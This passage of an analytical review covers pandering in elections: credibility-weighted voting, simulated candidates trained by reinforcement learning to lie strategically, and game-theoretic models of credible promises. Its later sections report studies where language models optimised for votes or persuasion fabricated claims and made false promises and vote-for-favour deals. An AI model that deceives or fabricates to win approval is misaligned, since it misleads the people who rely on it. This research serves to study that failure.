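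Because only relative credibility counts, a liar is safer when her colleagues have also lied. If voters had already caught her three colleagues lying on earlier issues, reducing each one's credibility to 0.6, hers would have to fall below 0.36 before the cap could pass. That would take ten lies at β₁ = 0.9, so credibility gives voters little guidance when everyone on the committee has a poor record.

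FRD therefore protects voters well against representatives who openly disagree with them, but less well against those who pretend to agree. The model's equations alone do not show which effect matters more, because that depends on how often each occurs and how quickly credibility falls.

### What the penalties take for granted

Because the lies of losing candidates stay hidden, voters treat a loser who misreported all nine positions exactly like an honest one. If an earlier term damaged her reputation, she even regains 1% of it. A candidate with poor prospects can therefore lie without penalty until a lie gets her elected. Lying is riskier in real campaigns, since opponents and journalists go through a candidate's old speeches before polling day.

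The rule can also punish people who have not lied. A councillor may sincerely support a bus lane, then change her mind after the election when she reads an engineer's report. In the model, her positions never change, so a vote against her platform always proves that she lied. Real voters who applied the rule would cut her credibility by the same 5% or 10% as if she had. The penalty would also be the same for a lie about a bus lane as for one about the town's largest building project. Every voter applies it equally, including those who are pleased with how the councillor voted. Voter E in the town shares the councillor's real view of the rent cap but discounts her next platform as heavily as the voters she misled.

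All four rates are assumed rather than measured from voters' behaviour. Sun and colleagues chose the two values of β₁ after a trial simulation of one round and fixed β₂ and β₃ "for simplicity".

Voters in the model also do not consider whether punishing a candidate is worth it. Even if a voter knows that a candidate with a credibility of 0.45 will vote her way on eight of the next nine issues, and that every other candidate will do so on only three, she must still refuse to approve that candidate. A real voter might well forgive the candidate, and a candidate who counts on forgiveness has less reason to be honest.

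The most restrictive assumption is that representatives always vote according to their true positions. At β₁ = 0.9, a councillor with six exposed lies has a credibility of 0.53, and a seventh would rule out her re-election at the next poll. In the model she still votes according to her true position and exposes the seventh lie. A real councillor might protect her reputation by keeping her promise, and the game theory of repeated elections centres on this choice. Leaving it out probably makes the credibility penalty look weaker than it is, because the penalty in the model can remove liars but cannot make them keep their promises.

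### Letting representatives vote first

Much of the trouble in the rent-cap example arises because the voters divide their weight before the councillors vote, so they have to rely on what Abramowitz and Mattei call the representatives' "professed intentions". Their design can reverse this order. Representatives first cast public votes that they can't change, voters then have time to move their weight, and the result is counted only after that.

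With this order, the 30 supporters of the cap see the fifth councillor vote against it. They give their units to the three councillors who voted for it, and the cap passes by 30 to 20 the first time. Nobody needs to track credibility. The false platform may still win the liar her seat, but it no longer brings her any voting weight from voters who are paying attention.

FRD depends on voters' attention, because an idle voter's unit still goes by default to the whole committee, including members who lied. In simulations by Abramowitz and Mattei with 301 voters, 21 representatives and 150 issues, the benefit over RD was minimal when fewer than 20% of voters delegated. The share of decisions that matched the voter majority rose by ten percentage points when about 60% delegated, and by almost twenty when 80% did. Sun and colleagues assume full participation throughout, which is the most favourable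 case for FRD.

Uneven attention can overturn a majority even if nobody lies. Suppose four of the five councillors honestly support the rent cap, along with 30 of the 50 voters, but only the 20 opposing voters move their weight. The default gives the four supporting councillors 24 units and the opposing councillor 6. Delegation gives the opposing councillor another 20, so the cap fails by 26 to 24. At least six of the 30 supporting voters would have to move their weight too for the cap to pass. Abramowitz and Mattei suggest that some people may welcome this, since it lets a minority that cares deeply outvote a majority that hardly cares. But it also helps a panderer, who needs to mislead only the voters who are not watching.

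### Weights that stay fixed for a whole term

Setting the weights once and leaving them alone would be less work for voters, and several proposals do this. In *proxy voting*, each voter gives her vote to one of a set of candidates, and each candidate's weight is proportional to the number of votes received. *Liquid democracy* also lets people pass on the votes they have received. *Selecting Representative Bodies* (Revel, Boehmer and colleagues, 2023) describes both in one mathematical framework, as different ways of weighting the members of a representative body.

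Proxy voting on many issues gives candidates an incentive to pander. In *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes*, Cohensius, Manor and colleagues (2016) studied a large population in which only a few people vote themselves, and everyone else gives her vote to the active voter whose positions are nearest to her own. Each person has a fixed probability of disagreeing with the majority on any yes-or-no issue. If there are many issues, almost everyone who usually sides with the majority picks the same proxy, the active voter who disagrees with the majority least often. When most people usually side with the majority, this proxy holds more than half of the votes and decides everything alone, an outcome Cohensius and colleagues call a "dictatorship of the best expert".

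An honest dictator of this sort can follow the majority more closely than a group of voters with equal weights. Suppose people's rates of disagreement with the majority are spread evenly between 0 and 66%. Five active voters with equal weights would go against the majority on about 20% of issues, while the most conformist of the five, deciding alone, would do so on only about 11%.

However, Cohensius and colleagues assume that nobody misreports her positions. If one of the five claimed to hold the majority position on every issue, she would be the nearest proxy for everybody who sides with the majority on most issues, about three quarters of the people in this example. She could then decide every issue according to her true positions, whereas a successful panderer on an ordinary committee has only one vote among several.

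*Weighted representative democracy* (Pivato and Soh, 2020) describes a system that comes closer to a remedy. Each voter can choose any legislator as her representative, and legislators with more supporters carry more weight. *Approval Voting & Majority Judgment in Weighted Representative Democracy* (Soh Voutsa, 2020) defines a legislator's weight exactly, as the number of her supporters multiplied by 2p − 1, where p is the average probability that she and a supporter will agree on a future issue. So 2p − 1 is the chance of agreement minus the chance of disagreement. A legislator with 100 supporters and a p of 0.9 has a weight of 80, while one with 300 supporters and a p of 0.6 has a weight of 60.

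The factor has a similar effect to credibility. Suppose a panderer attracts 300 supporters with a platform that matches their views on 90% of issues, but her true positions match on only 50%. If p is based on her platform, her weight is 240. If p is based on how she will actually vote, her weight is zero, so pandering has won her a seat but no voting power.

Everything therefore depends on how one estimates p. According to Soh Voutsa, the original proposal does this either with surveys and forecasts or through a mechanism that makes honest reporting worthwhile. An earlier abstract by Pivato and Soh (2019), also titled *Weighted representative democracy*, bases the weight partly on each voter's stated confidence in her legislator's judgement. That confidence may come only from a good campaign, so this version seems the easiest for candidates to exploit.

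Pivato and Soh proved that in a very large electorate, the weighted legislature almost always reaches the same decision as a referendum would. The proof takes the probabilities of agreement as given, so it does not cover what happens when candidates distort them. It also assumes that a legislator's supporters agree or disagree with her independently of one another, and that near-ties become very unlikely as the electorate grows.

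Abramowitz and Mattei found much less encouraging results for fixed weights. In their simulations, voters divided their units once for all issues, among all the representatives they approved of, their three favourites or just one. None of these schemes brought decisions closer to the majority's wishes than equal weights did, but choosing representatives anew on each issue did. The two findings are compatible. The simulated voters had coin-flip preferences, so they split almost evenly on every issue, and more evenly the more voters there were, which violates the condition about near-ties. The simulated weights also lacked the factor 2p − 1. Fixed weights may well do better in electorates with clear majorities, but a legislator who breaks her first promise would still keep her weight until the term ends.

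## Computer simulations of candidates who learn how much to misreport

The credibility rules set the penalty for each exposed lie but don't determine how many lies a clever candidate would tell. That number is hard to work out by hand, because a lie told now affects every later election and nobody knows what future voters will want. So Sun and colleagues ran computer simulations in which candidates learned from experience how much to lie.

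### The simulated elections

Each election has 50 voters and ten candidates competing for five seats. The committee decides nine issues before the next election, and a run lasts 100 rounds, or 900 decisions. In every round, coin flips give everyone except malicious candidates positions on nine new issues. Up to three candidates are strategic, either all selfish or all malicious, and the rest are honest. Voters cut a representative's credibility by 10% or 5% for each exposed lie (β₁ = 0.9 or 0.95). Sun and colleagues ran each setting with ten random seeds and averaged the results.

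Only the candidates learn; the voters apply the same rules for all 100 rounds. Sun and colleagues suggest that later work study voters who also learn.

With elections every four years, 100 rounds would take 400 years. The simulated candidates also value the last election as much as the first, so their reputations matter more to them than to a politician who hopes for two or three terms. But they know which round they are in, and nothing deters them from lying in the last one.

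### How a candidate learns

The simulations model the candidate's task as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of repeated choice. In each round the candidate sees the current situation, picks an option and receives a reward, and then the situation changes. The next situation may depend only on the current one and the candidate's choice, not on anything earlier. The simulations meet this condition because credibility sums up all of a candidate's past lies in one number.

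A full description of a selfish candidate's situation takes 461 numbers: 450 voter positions, nine positions of her own, her credibility and the round. This was too many for efficient training, so Sun and colleagues replaced the voter positions with the level of support for each issue, which leaves 20 numbers.

The simulations also simplify the candidate's choice. Instead of choosing among 512 platforms, she chooses the maximum number of lies she is willing to tell, from zero to nine. A separate program, which unlike the candidate has access to every voter's list, then finds the platform with the most approvals within that limit, so the candidate learns only how much to lie.

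The candidate learns with a *deep Q-network* (DQN), a neural network that estimates the total reward each option will bring by the end of the run. The candidate usually takes the option with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. After each round, the network moves its estimate for the chosen option towards the reward just received plus its highest estimate for the next round. An option that wins a seat now but ruins the candidate's credibility gradually gets a lower estimate. Training three malicious candidates for a million rounds took about 60 hours on one computer.

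The two types of candidate learn from different rewards:

- A selfish candidate is rewarded only if she wins a seat that she would have lost by being honest. Her reward is then the share of the committee's decisions that match her true positions.
- Malicious candidates share one reward, which is the share of decisions that their pandering changed. They always vote against the majority, so nearly all of these changes go against it too.

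One network controls all the malicious candidates, so they can coordinate, whereas selfish candidates act separately. Sun and colleagues trained a single selfish candidate and used copies of her when they needed two or three, so each copy behaves as if all her rivals were honest. Solving the full game, in which each selfish candidate anticipates the others, would have taken too much computing.

### Why restraint beats copying the majority

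Sun and colleagues compared the trained candidates with three simple strategies in an RD at β₁ = 0.95. The first announces a random platform, the second picks a random number of lies and lets the program choose them, and the third copies the majority on every issue. A single malicious candidate who learned did better than all three strategies, and the lead was larger with two or three such candidates. The learners were ahead even with very little training, so a fairly crude policy may do well.

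A rough calculation shows why copying the majority works badly over many rounds. A malicious candidate who does this lies on all nine issues. After one term her credibility is 0.63 and she can expect about two approvals, down from 32. She then waits about 36 rounds before voters who agree with her on only five issues will approve of her again. The next wait is longer, so she serves about three terms in 100 rounds.

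A candidate can get about 28 approvals with four well-chosen lies, which usually wins a seat. Her credibility then stays above 0.8, and she can serve about six terms. In some rounds the electorate suits her and one lie is enough. Such a term lowers her credibility by less than 3%, and she regains this after three rounds out of office. A candidate who recognises these rounds can return to office repeatedly. The learning candidates see the level of support for each issue, which helps them recognise such rounds.

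### Penalty rate and voting system

Selfish candidates earned less in FRD than in RD in every setting, but their earnings differed far more between the two penalty rates than between the two systems. The share of decisions that went against the voter majority, however, depended much more on the voting system than on the penalty rate.

The size of the first effect follows from how credibility recovers. A candidate who spends half of the 100 rounds in office can regain enough credibility to offset about 34 lies at β₁ = 0.95, but only about 17 under the harsher penalty of β₁ = 0.9. The voting system does not affect her chances of being elected, since voters approve of candidates in the same way in both systems. It only changes how many decisions go her way once she has a seat. In an RD, if each of her four colleagues is equally likely to take either side, she gets her way on 69% of issues. In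 an FRD the voters' majority usually decides, so the figure is closer to half.

Malicious candidates also earned less in FRD, however many there were, but the penalty rate made much less difference to them than to selfish candidates. Each additional strategic candidate usually did about as much damage as the one before. The exception was malicious candidates at the milder penalty rate, because voters' tolerance gave them more room to coordinate.

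FRD followed the majority much more closely than RD in Sun and colleagues' simulations. Over 30% of decisions in RD went against the majority even with no selfish candidates, compared with under 15% in FRD with three selfish candidates and the milder penalty.

We can learn little about pandering from this contrast, because the RD figure comes from elections in which everybody was honest. An honest RD committee often goes against the majority, since its members' positions are also set by coin flips. Five members chosen at random would do so half the time, but elections favour candidates who share the voters' views, which lowers the figure to about 35% by a rough calculation. An honest FRD goes against the majority on at most about 3% of issues, excluding the roughly 11% on which 50 voters split 25 to 25. Most of FRD's lead therefore exists even when everyone is honest.

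A fairer test of resistance to pandering compares each system with and without panderers. Malicious candidates raised the RD figure by perhaps 15 percentage points, to about 50%. The FRD figure rose from a few per cent to near or below 15%, with little difference between malicious and selfish strategic candidates. On these numbers, FRD probably resists pandering better, but by much less than the headline comparison suggests.

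### One long round and many short ones

Sun and colleagues also simulated a single round with 900 issues, in which one malicious candidate copied the majority on every issue to win a seat and then voted against it every time. In RD, about 68% of decisions went against the majority.

Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same figure. With 900 issues, even the most popular honest candidates agree with the majority only slightly more than half the time, so the other four members' votes are almost like coin flips. The malicious member always votes against the majority, which therefore loses if at least two of the other four do the same. That happens in 11 of the 16 possible cases, or 68.75%. Without the malicious member, the majority would lose about half the time, so one dishonest member raises its loss rate by nearly 19 percentage points.

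When voters ignored lies (β₁ = 1), RD did better than FRD because the liar can decide the outcome, as in the rent-cap example. Suppose 28 of the 50 voters are in the majority, which is about the average. If three honest members agree with them, they receive only 21 units between them but need more than 25. The majority can therefore win only if all four honest members agree with it, so it loses at least 15 decisions out of 16, compared with 11 in RD.

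Once voters punished lies even slightly, FRD became far better than RD. The length of the round helps to explain this. With two honest members on the majority's side, the liar can no longer change the outcome when her credibility falls below 0.24. At β₁ = 0.95 this takes 28 lies, about 3% of a round with 900 issues. In a round with nine issues she never gets that far, and even at β₁ = 0.9 nine lies leave her credibility at 0.39. When rounds are short, voters have to rely mainly on the next election to stop her.

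Sun and colleagues compare the 68% in the single long round with the 50% that several malicious candidates achieved over 100 short rounds, and conclude that regular elections are essential to upholding the will of the people. However, the two simulations also differ in the number of issues per round. In a short round of only nine issues, some honest candidates agree with the majority on six or seven by luck, and voters elect them. Four such members and one malicious member would go against the majority on roughly 55% of decisions. Most of the drop from 68% to 50% could therefore come from the shorter rounds.

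The conclusion about elections still looks right, but for another reason. Three malicious members who never faced re-election would hold three of the five seats and could decide every issue in an RD against the majority. When they faced elections and voters who remembered lies, they decided about half the issues that way.

### Other electorates

Coin-flip preferences are unrealistic, so Sun and colleagues repeated the simulations with a single strategic candidate and three other kinds of electorate. In the *similar* electorate, every voter and honest candidate wants 1 on an issue with probability 3/4. In the *dissimilar* electorate, the probability is 3/4 for voters but 1/4 for honest candidates. In the *polarised* electorate, it is 1/4 for half the voters, 3/4 for the other half, and 1/2 for candidates. Selfish candidates' positions follow the same pattern as honest candidates' positions.

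FRD followed the majority better in all three electorates. Its lead was largest in the dissimilar electorate and smallest in the similar one. A malicious candidate did slightly more damage than a selfish one in RD, but almost no more in FRD.

The size of FRD's lead again has little to do with pandering. The table shows how often a committee of five honest candidates, picked at random, would go against the majority. It leaves out ties and the improvement that elections bring.

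| Electorate | RD | FRD | FRD's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50% | 3% | 47 |
| Polarised | 50% | 3% | 47 |
| Similar | 10% | 0.1% | 10 |
| Dissimilar | 90% | 24% | 66 |

Honest committees without a strategic candidate give the same order that Sun and colleagues found with one. FRD lets voters shift their weight to the politicians who agree with them, which helps greatly when few politicians share the public's views but makes little difference when most do.

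### Language models trained on voters' choices

Candidates in these simulations announce lists of 0s and 1s. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to write campaign speeches that win votes, and measured whether the speeches became less truthful.

The models worked from biographies of candidates for the US Congress, 1,024 for training and another 1,024 for testing. They had to write one paragraph that was as compelling as possible while staying faithful to the biography. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 voters, each with a short personal description. Some were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each voter read two speeches for the same candidate, wrote down some thoughts and picked one of the speeches.

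El and Zou used two training methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate the speech that most voters preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. In *text feedback*, the model also learns to predict what the voters thought of both speeches. El and Zou then compared speeches by the trained and untrained models. The excess win rate in the table is the trained model's share of the votes minus 50%, so 4.87 means it won 54.87% of the votes.

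| Model and training | Excess win rate (points) | Speeches with disinformation, before and after | Speeches with populist language, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.41 | 5.70% → 6.97% | 26.69% → 30.01% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 3.04 | 5.70% → 7.23% | 26.69% → 29.87% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 4.16 | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.45% |
| Llama, text feedback | 4.87 | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.97% |

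The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism, but these figures come from different models. The vote gain comes from Llama with text feedback, while the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.41 points in votes. The percentages are also relative increases. For Llama with text feedback, disinformation rose by 26%, which is 1.33 percentage points, or about 14 more speeches out of 1,024.

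Such a small change is hard to measure reliably. A third language model, GPT-4o, checked every speech for disinformation three times. For Llama with text feedback, the three checks gave 6.84%, 6.93% and 5.47%, while one check of the untrained model's speeches gave 5.66%. The vote gains are also not closely related to the amount of disinformation. Text feedback won Llama more votes than rejection fine-tuning did, with the same amount of disinformation.

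El and Zou's measure of disinformation is also much narrower than pandering. It flags any number or statistic that is missing from the biography, so it would cover an invented crime figure but not a false promise of a rent cap. The measure of populism flags phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which a candidate may sincerely mean.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won by larger margins, between 3.99 and 7.10 points. Populist language rose by an average of 19.3% in relative terms, but average disinformation did not change. The models could evidently win votes without inventing more figures, so winning looks more firmly linked to populist language than to disinformation.

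The simulated voters could not punish false claims. They saw two speeches but not the biography, so they could not spot an invented number. They had no memory of earlier elections, and the candidates never took office. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, which might reduce the problem. They did test their method on real people, who preferred the trained model's text in 56% of comparisons, but those texts were product descriptions.

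Voters played by language models may also judge candidates differently from the voters in Sun and colleagues' model. *ElecTwit* (2026) describes simulated elections in which language models played both candidates and voters, and reports no noticeable correlation between a candidate's similarity to the voters and winning. A moderate effect could have gone unnoticed in only twelve simulations, but the result is a reason not to assume that such voters choose by counting shared positions.

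### Adding a penalty or a memory

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) later added the penalty that El and Zou's training lacked, though in a courtroom setting based on records of historical trials at the Old Bailey in London. A small language model acted as prosecutor and had to argue from a fixed list of evidence, so any claim the list didn't support was a fabrication. A second model acted as a juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three arguments.

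When the prosecutor was rewarded only for changing the juror's belief, it became more persuasive and less honest. With a sceptical juror who started at a 10% chance of convicting, training the smaller of two main models increased the average rise in that chance from 49 to 86 percentage points. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The prosecutor invented more when the juror was harder to persuade, with false information in 73% of cases after training with a neutral juror and in nearly all cases after training with the sceptical one.

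Wei and colleagues then tried several remedies. Combining a penalty for dishonest tactics with instructions on acceptable ones and a few honest examples gave the best balance of persuasion and honesty. This supports the idea that a penalty can restrain a learning persuader. But the penalty relied on a judge who could check each claim against the complete evidence, and voters rarely have such a judge during a campaign.

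As training went on, the models became worse at recognising their own false claims, even when asked directly whether a statement was true, so not all their fabrications were lies. A candidate who panders, by contrast, knows her true positions. Teaching the models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) simulates voters with a memory. Groups of five language models played a game in which each could keep tokens or contribute them to a common pool. In many of the experiments, every five rounds they elected a manager who could reward or punish the others. The models saw the full history of the game, including everyone's public promises. They did not learn between games, so the study shows how existing models behave, not which strategies succeed.

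Punishment changed the models' actions more than their promises. Qwen Plus contributed nothing when it played without a manager or messages. When it had both, it contributed in 56% to 76% of its turns, but 13% to 33% of its promises were still false. Paying the manager a salary also changed the campaigns. Only two of the six models offered each other private deals when the manager was unpaid, but all except GPT-4o did when the job had a salary, and some of these deals were for favours in exchange for votes.

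The voters rarely used their power to remove a manager. Groups of a single model never did so in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in only 8.3% of theirs. This could count against any penalty that depends on voters acting on what they remember, but Seyedin and colleagues found that members contributed in 99% to 100% of their turns in the main experiment with mixed groups, so those voters had little reason to want a new manager.

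## Game theory of repeated elections: when promises are believed and kept

The representatives in Sun and colleagues' model break every false promise they make. Economists have used game theory to work out when a politician would instead keep a promise she would rather break, to protect her reputation. In their models, voters judge a platform by what they expect the candidate to want once she is in office.

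### The commitment problem

Suppose a candidate cares about policy and will never face another election after this one. If she wins, she faces no penalty for breaking a promise, so she does what she prefers. Voters who know her preferences can foresee this and ignore the promise. Economists call such a statement *cheap talk*, because anyone can make it without penalty and it is not binding. If some statement did win votes, every candidate would make it whatever she intended to do, so voters would learn nothing from it.

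In 1987 and 1988 the economist Alberto Alesina challenged the standard theory of elections, which predicts that two candidates competing for middle voters will offer similar, moderate policies. He argued that this prediction fails if candidates cannot bind themselves to their platforms. Alesina and Spear (1987), in *An Overlapping Generations Model of Electoral Competition*, prove this for politicians who serve a single term. The winner carries out her own ideal policy, and voters expect her to. However much she enjoys office, she already has it, so even a slight policy preference decides what she does.

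American voting records suggest that the problem is real. *Credibility and Policy Convergence* examines votes in the US House of Representatives from 1946 to 1994, using very close elections, where the winner is decided almost by chance. If representatives moderated their positions to win votes, large changes in their chances of winning should affect how they vote. The records are more consistent with representatives following their own preferences than with moderating.

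### How a reputation can make promises credible

Repeated elections give a candidate a reason to keep her promises, because she may need voters to believe her again. Aragonès, Palfrey and Postlewaite (2006), in *Political Reputations and Campaign Promises*, work out how much she can credibly promise.

A left candidate and a right candidate compete in an endless series of elections. Policies lie on a line from −1 to 1. In the town, −1 could mean no limit on rents and 1 a complete freeze. The median voter, who has as many voters to her left as to her right, wants 0, and the candidate she prefers wins. Before each election, each candidate gets a new ideal point, drawn at random between −1 and 0 for the left candidate and between 0 and 1 for the right, with all values equally likely. Everyone learns both points. The new draws represent new issues, such as rents at one election and the stadium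 at the next. Voters and candidates care only about how far the policy is from their own ideal points.

In each election, the candidates make promises, the voters choose a winner, and the winner sets the policy. Voters believe a candidate's promise if she has never broken one before and keeping this one will be in her interest. Once she breaks a promise, they never believe her again and expect her to carry out her ideal policy. They may still vote for her if they prefer that policy to the one they expect from her opponent.

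The winner therefore weighs the immediate gain from breaking her promise against the later loss of credibility. If she promised a policy at distance d from her ideal point, she gains d once by breaking the promise. The loss depends on how useful it is to her to be believed in later elections.

Suppose a candidate's rival is already discredited, and their ideal points are on opposite sides of the median voter, hers at distance a and the rival's at distance b. If a is smaller than b, she wins without promising anything. If a exceeds b by more than the largest promise voters will believe, she loses whatever she promises. Being believed helps her only between these cases, where she wins by promising a policy on her own side at distance b from the median voter. That policy is a − b from her ideal point, while her rival's is a + b from it, so she gains 2b.

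Averaged over all the draws, this gain is (1 − (1 − d)³)/3 per election, where d is now the largest promise that voters believe. The average is the same if her rival is also credible. The *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1, gives the value of the next election relative to the present one. All future elections together therefore count δ + δ² + δ³ + …, or δ/(1 − δ), times as much as the present one. She keeps her promise if

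d ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − (1 − d)³)/3.

The largest d that satisfies this condition is the *largest credible promise*. It is zero if δ is at most 1/2, and equals 3/2 × (1 − √((4 − 5δ)/(3δ))) if δ is between 1/2 and 3/4. When δ is 3/4 it reaches 1, so every promise up to the median voter's position is credible.

| Discount factor δ | Largest credible promise | Average distance of policy from the median voter |
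|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.6 and ideal points of −0.7 and 0.5, the right candidate wins if promises aren't credible, because she is closer to 0, and the policy is 0.5. If promises can be credible, the left candidate can move by up to 0.38, so she promises −0.32. The right candidate matches her with 0.32 and wins, since Aragonès and colleagues settle ties in favour of the candidate who could have offered more. Breaking this promise would gain the right candidate 0.18, but she would lose the value of being believed, which is about 0.25 per election, or 0.38 over all future elections, so she keeps it. If the left candidate had promised 0, nobody would have believed her, because she could have gained 0.7 by breaking the promise.

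In this equilibrium, the winner announces a policy she does not prefer, but voters know her preference and know she will keep her promise, so nobody is deceived. She keeps it because voters would stop believing her if she broke it. Her platform, which would have been false without that threat, is therefore an ordinary response to what voters want.

### What makes promises more or less credible

Aragonès and colleagues interpret the discount factor, δ, as a candidate's patience multiplied by the chance that she will run again. With a patience of 0.9 and a two-in-three chance of running again, δ is 0.6. If that chance falls below five in nine, voters believe none of her promises. Young candidates should therefore be more credible than old ones, other things being equal. Promises should also be less credible when there are more candidates, because each has a smaller chance of winning later and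 so gains less from a good reputation.

Polarisation makes promises more credible. When candidates' ideal points are further from the centre, losing to the other side hurts more, so a reputation that helps to win elections is worth more. Promises are also more credible if a candidate's dislike of a policy grows faster than its distance from her ideal point. A small concession then hurts her very little, and some promise is credible at any discount factor above zero.

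The model is less reliable when the winner's preferences can change after the election. The councillor who reads an engineer's report and turns against the bus lane may now oppose it strongly enough to break her promise, despite the damage to her reputation. Voters will sometimes believe promises that candidates later break, and candidates have less reason to protect a reputation they are likely to lose anyway.

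The result also extends to several issues, but only if one voter's choice between any two policies always matches the majority's. The five-voter electorate that illustrated Anscombe's paradox has no such voter. Without such a voter, an equilibrium in which voters ignore all promises still exists, and Aragonès and colleagues only suggest that small promises might also be credible.

### Voters who hold out for more

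The median voter in this model accepts a smaller concession than she could get. In the example, the right candidate could have credibly promised 0.12, but 0.32 was enough to win. *Electoral Competition with Credible Promises and Strategic Voters* (Kumar, 2025), a draft marked as work in progress, considers voters who insist on the full concession. If the more moderate candidate offers a smaller concession than she credibly can, they treat her as a promise-breaker forever.

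The demand can backfire by reducing what candidates can credibly promise. A credible candidate now has to make concessions even in elections she would have won with her own ideal policy, while voters ask for none from a discredited one. This makes a good reputation less valuable, so candidates will give up less to keep it. Aragonès and colleagues predicted this trade-off but did not work it out. Kumar finds that at a discount factor of 0.7, the largest credible promise falls from 0.77 to 0.65.

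Kumar nevertheless concludes that all voters gain, which does not follow even from the draft's own formula. Under that formula, two credible candidates can make no credible promises unless the discount factor exceeds 2/3, although the draft gives the threshold as 3/5. At 0.6, voters who hold out would lose the whole benefit of credible promises, and the average policy would be 0.33 from the median voter instead of 0.22.

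The figure of 0.65 is doubtful too. In Kumar's calculation, a moderate winner moves the full distance even if this takes her past the median voter, so a candidate with an ideal point of −0.1 would end up at 0.55. If concessions stop at 0 and voters demand them whoever the rival is, being believed is worth only d(1 − d)²/2 per election. At a discount factor of 0.7, the largest credible promise is then about 0.07, and the average policy is 0.26 from the median voter instead of 0.05. Demanding concessions whoever the rival is leaves the median voter worse off at every discount factor above one half.

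The median voter can still gain by being selective. Suppose voters demand the full concession only when both candidates are credible, and accept a matching offer when one is discredited. A candidate then gets back, on average, when her rival is the more moderate one what she concedes when she is. The value of a good reputation therefore stays the same and the largest credible promise is still 0.77, but the average policy comes within 0.01 of the median voter's position. This requires voters to coordinate on a fairly complicated rule.

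### Shorter punishments

Permanent disbelief is harsh, so Kumar also studies voters who forgive after a fixed number of elections and accept a matching offer, as in the original model. Only the elections during the punishment then count towards what a candidate loses by breaking a promise. For a punishment of three elections, for example, δ + δ² + δ³ replaces δ/(1 − δ) in the condition. The table shows the effect at a discount factor of 0.7.

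| Elections for which voters disbelieve a promise-breaker | Largest credible promise | Average distance of policy from the median voter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| All | 0.77 | 0.05 |

Punishment that lasts only one election never works in this model, however patient the candidate is, because she would have to give up d now for a gain of less than d at the next election. Punishment that lasts ten elections works almost as well as permanent punishment, but with elections every four years that is 40 years, longer than most political careers.

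The case for permanent punishment depends on never having to use it. Candidates promise only what they will carry out, so voters lose nothing by making the threat as severe as possible. But if honest changes of mind sometimes lead to broken promises, permanent disbelief would discredit almost everyone who stays in politics long enough. A limited punishment would then probably serve voters better, even though it would make only smaller promises credible.

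### Voting officials out

Voters can also remove an official who behaves badly. In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) ask whether this power makes officials behave well in the long run. Their model has no campaign promises, but it describes effort that officials would rather avoid, and keeping an unwelcome promise is an example of such effort.

In each period, an official either works or shirks. Voters do not see her effort, only a sign of her performance that is sometimes misleading. They then keep her or replace her with a newcomer. The newcomer may be a good official, who always works, or an opportunist, who enjoys office but dislikes effort, and voters cannot tell which in advance. Voters think only about the current period, and a replaced official never returns.

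The result depends on whether voters could, in principle, motivate an opportunist to work in every period. Suppose the sign is either "pass" or "fail" and is correct with probability p, and effort costs an official a share κ of the benefit of holding office. Constant effort is then possible if

δ ≥ κ/(p − (1 − p)(1 − κ)).

If effort uses up 30% of the benefit and the sign is right 80% of the time, a discount factor of 0.46 is enough, but it must be at least 0.94 if the sign is right only 60% of the time.

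When the condition fails, voters cannot rely on opportunists, but in every equilibrium they eventually get a good official whom they keep permanently. Opportunists shirk so often that they eventually produce a record poor enough for voters to prefer a newcomer. A good official may also lose her post through bad luck, but she has some chance of earning a reputation so high that voters never want to risk replacing her.

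When the condition holds, some equilibria have officials who always work, but others have endless turnover and repeated shirking. In one of these, voters dismiss an official who passes in her first period and later fails once. They do so even though, given her record, she may still be more likely than a newcomer to be good, because they expect an opportunist with that record to shirk. An opportunist who expects dismissal has no reason to work, so the two expectations confirm each other, and good officials are dismissed too. Kartik and colleagues call this a trap of "excessive turnover".

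Voters need a lot of patience to reach the favourable long-run result. If one newcomer in 20 is good, voters will go through at least 20 officials on average before they find one to keep permanently. When good officials are rare and officials are easy to replace, almost every newcomer shirks in the meantime. The result also fails if officials retire or die, because voters must then search again, though the harm is small if this rarely happens. If no officials are good by nature, there is always an equilibrium in which everybody shirks for ever.

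Voters may also want to treat officials differently as their careers progress. *Political accountability under moral hazard* (Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos) finds that under the best re-election incentives, first-term politicians are among the most likely to lose and the hardest-working. Judging every term by the same standard may therefore waste some of voters' power.

### Whether voters would carry out the threat

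A threat to vote out every promise-breaker is weak because she may be the better choice at the next election. If she is, a voter who cares about future policy has no reason to reject her. The voters in Sun and colleagues' model would still reject her, because they treat credibility as a fixed multiplier.

Aragonès and colleagues avoid this weakness with a model in which voters punish a candidate by no longer believing her promises. Once voters stop believing her, she has no reputation to protect and does what she prefers, so they are right not to believe her. Voters can still elect her. At a discount factor of 0.6, a discredited candidate wins about 19% of elections against a credible rival, compared with half if both are credible.

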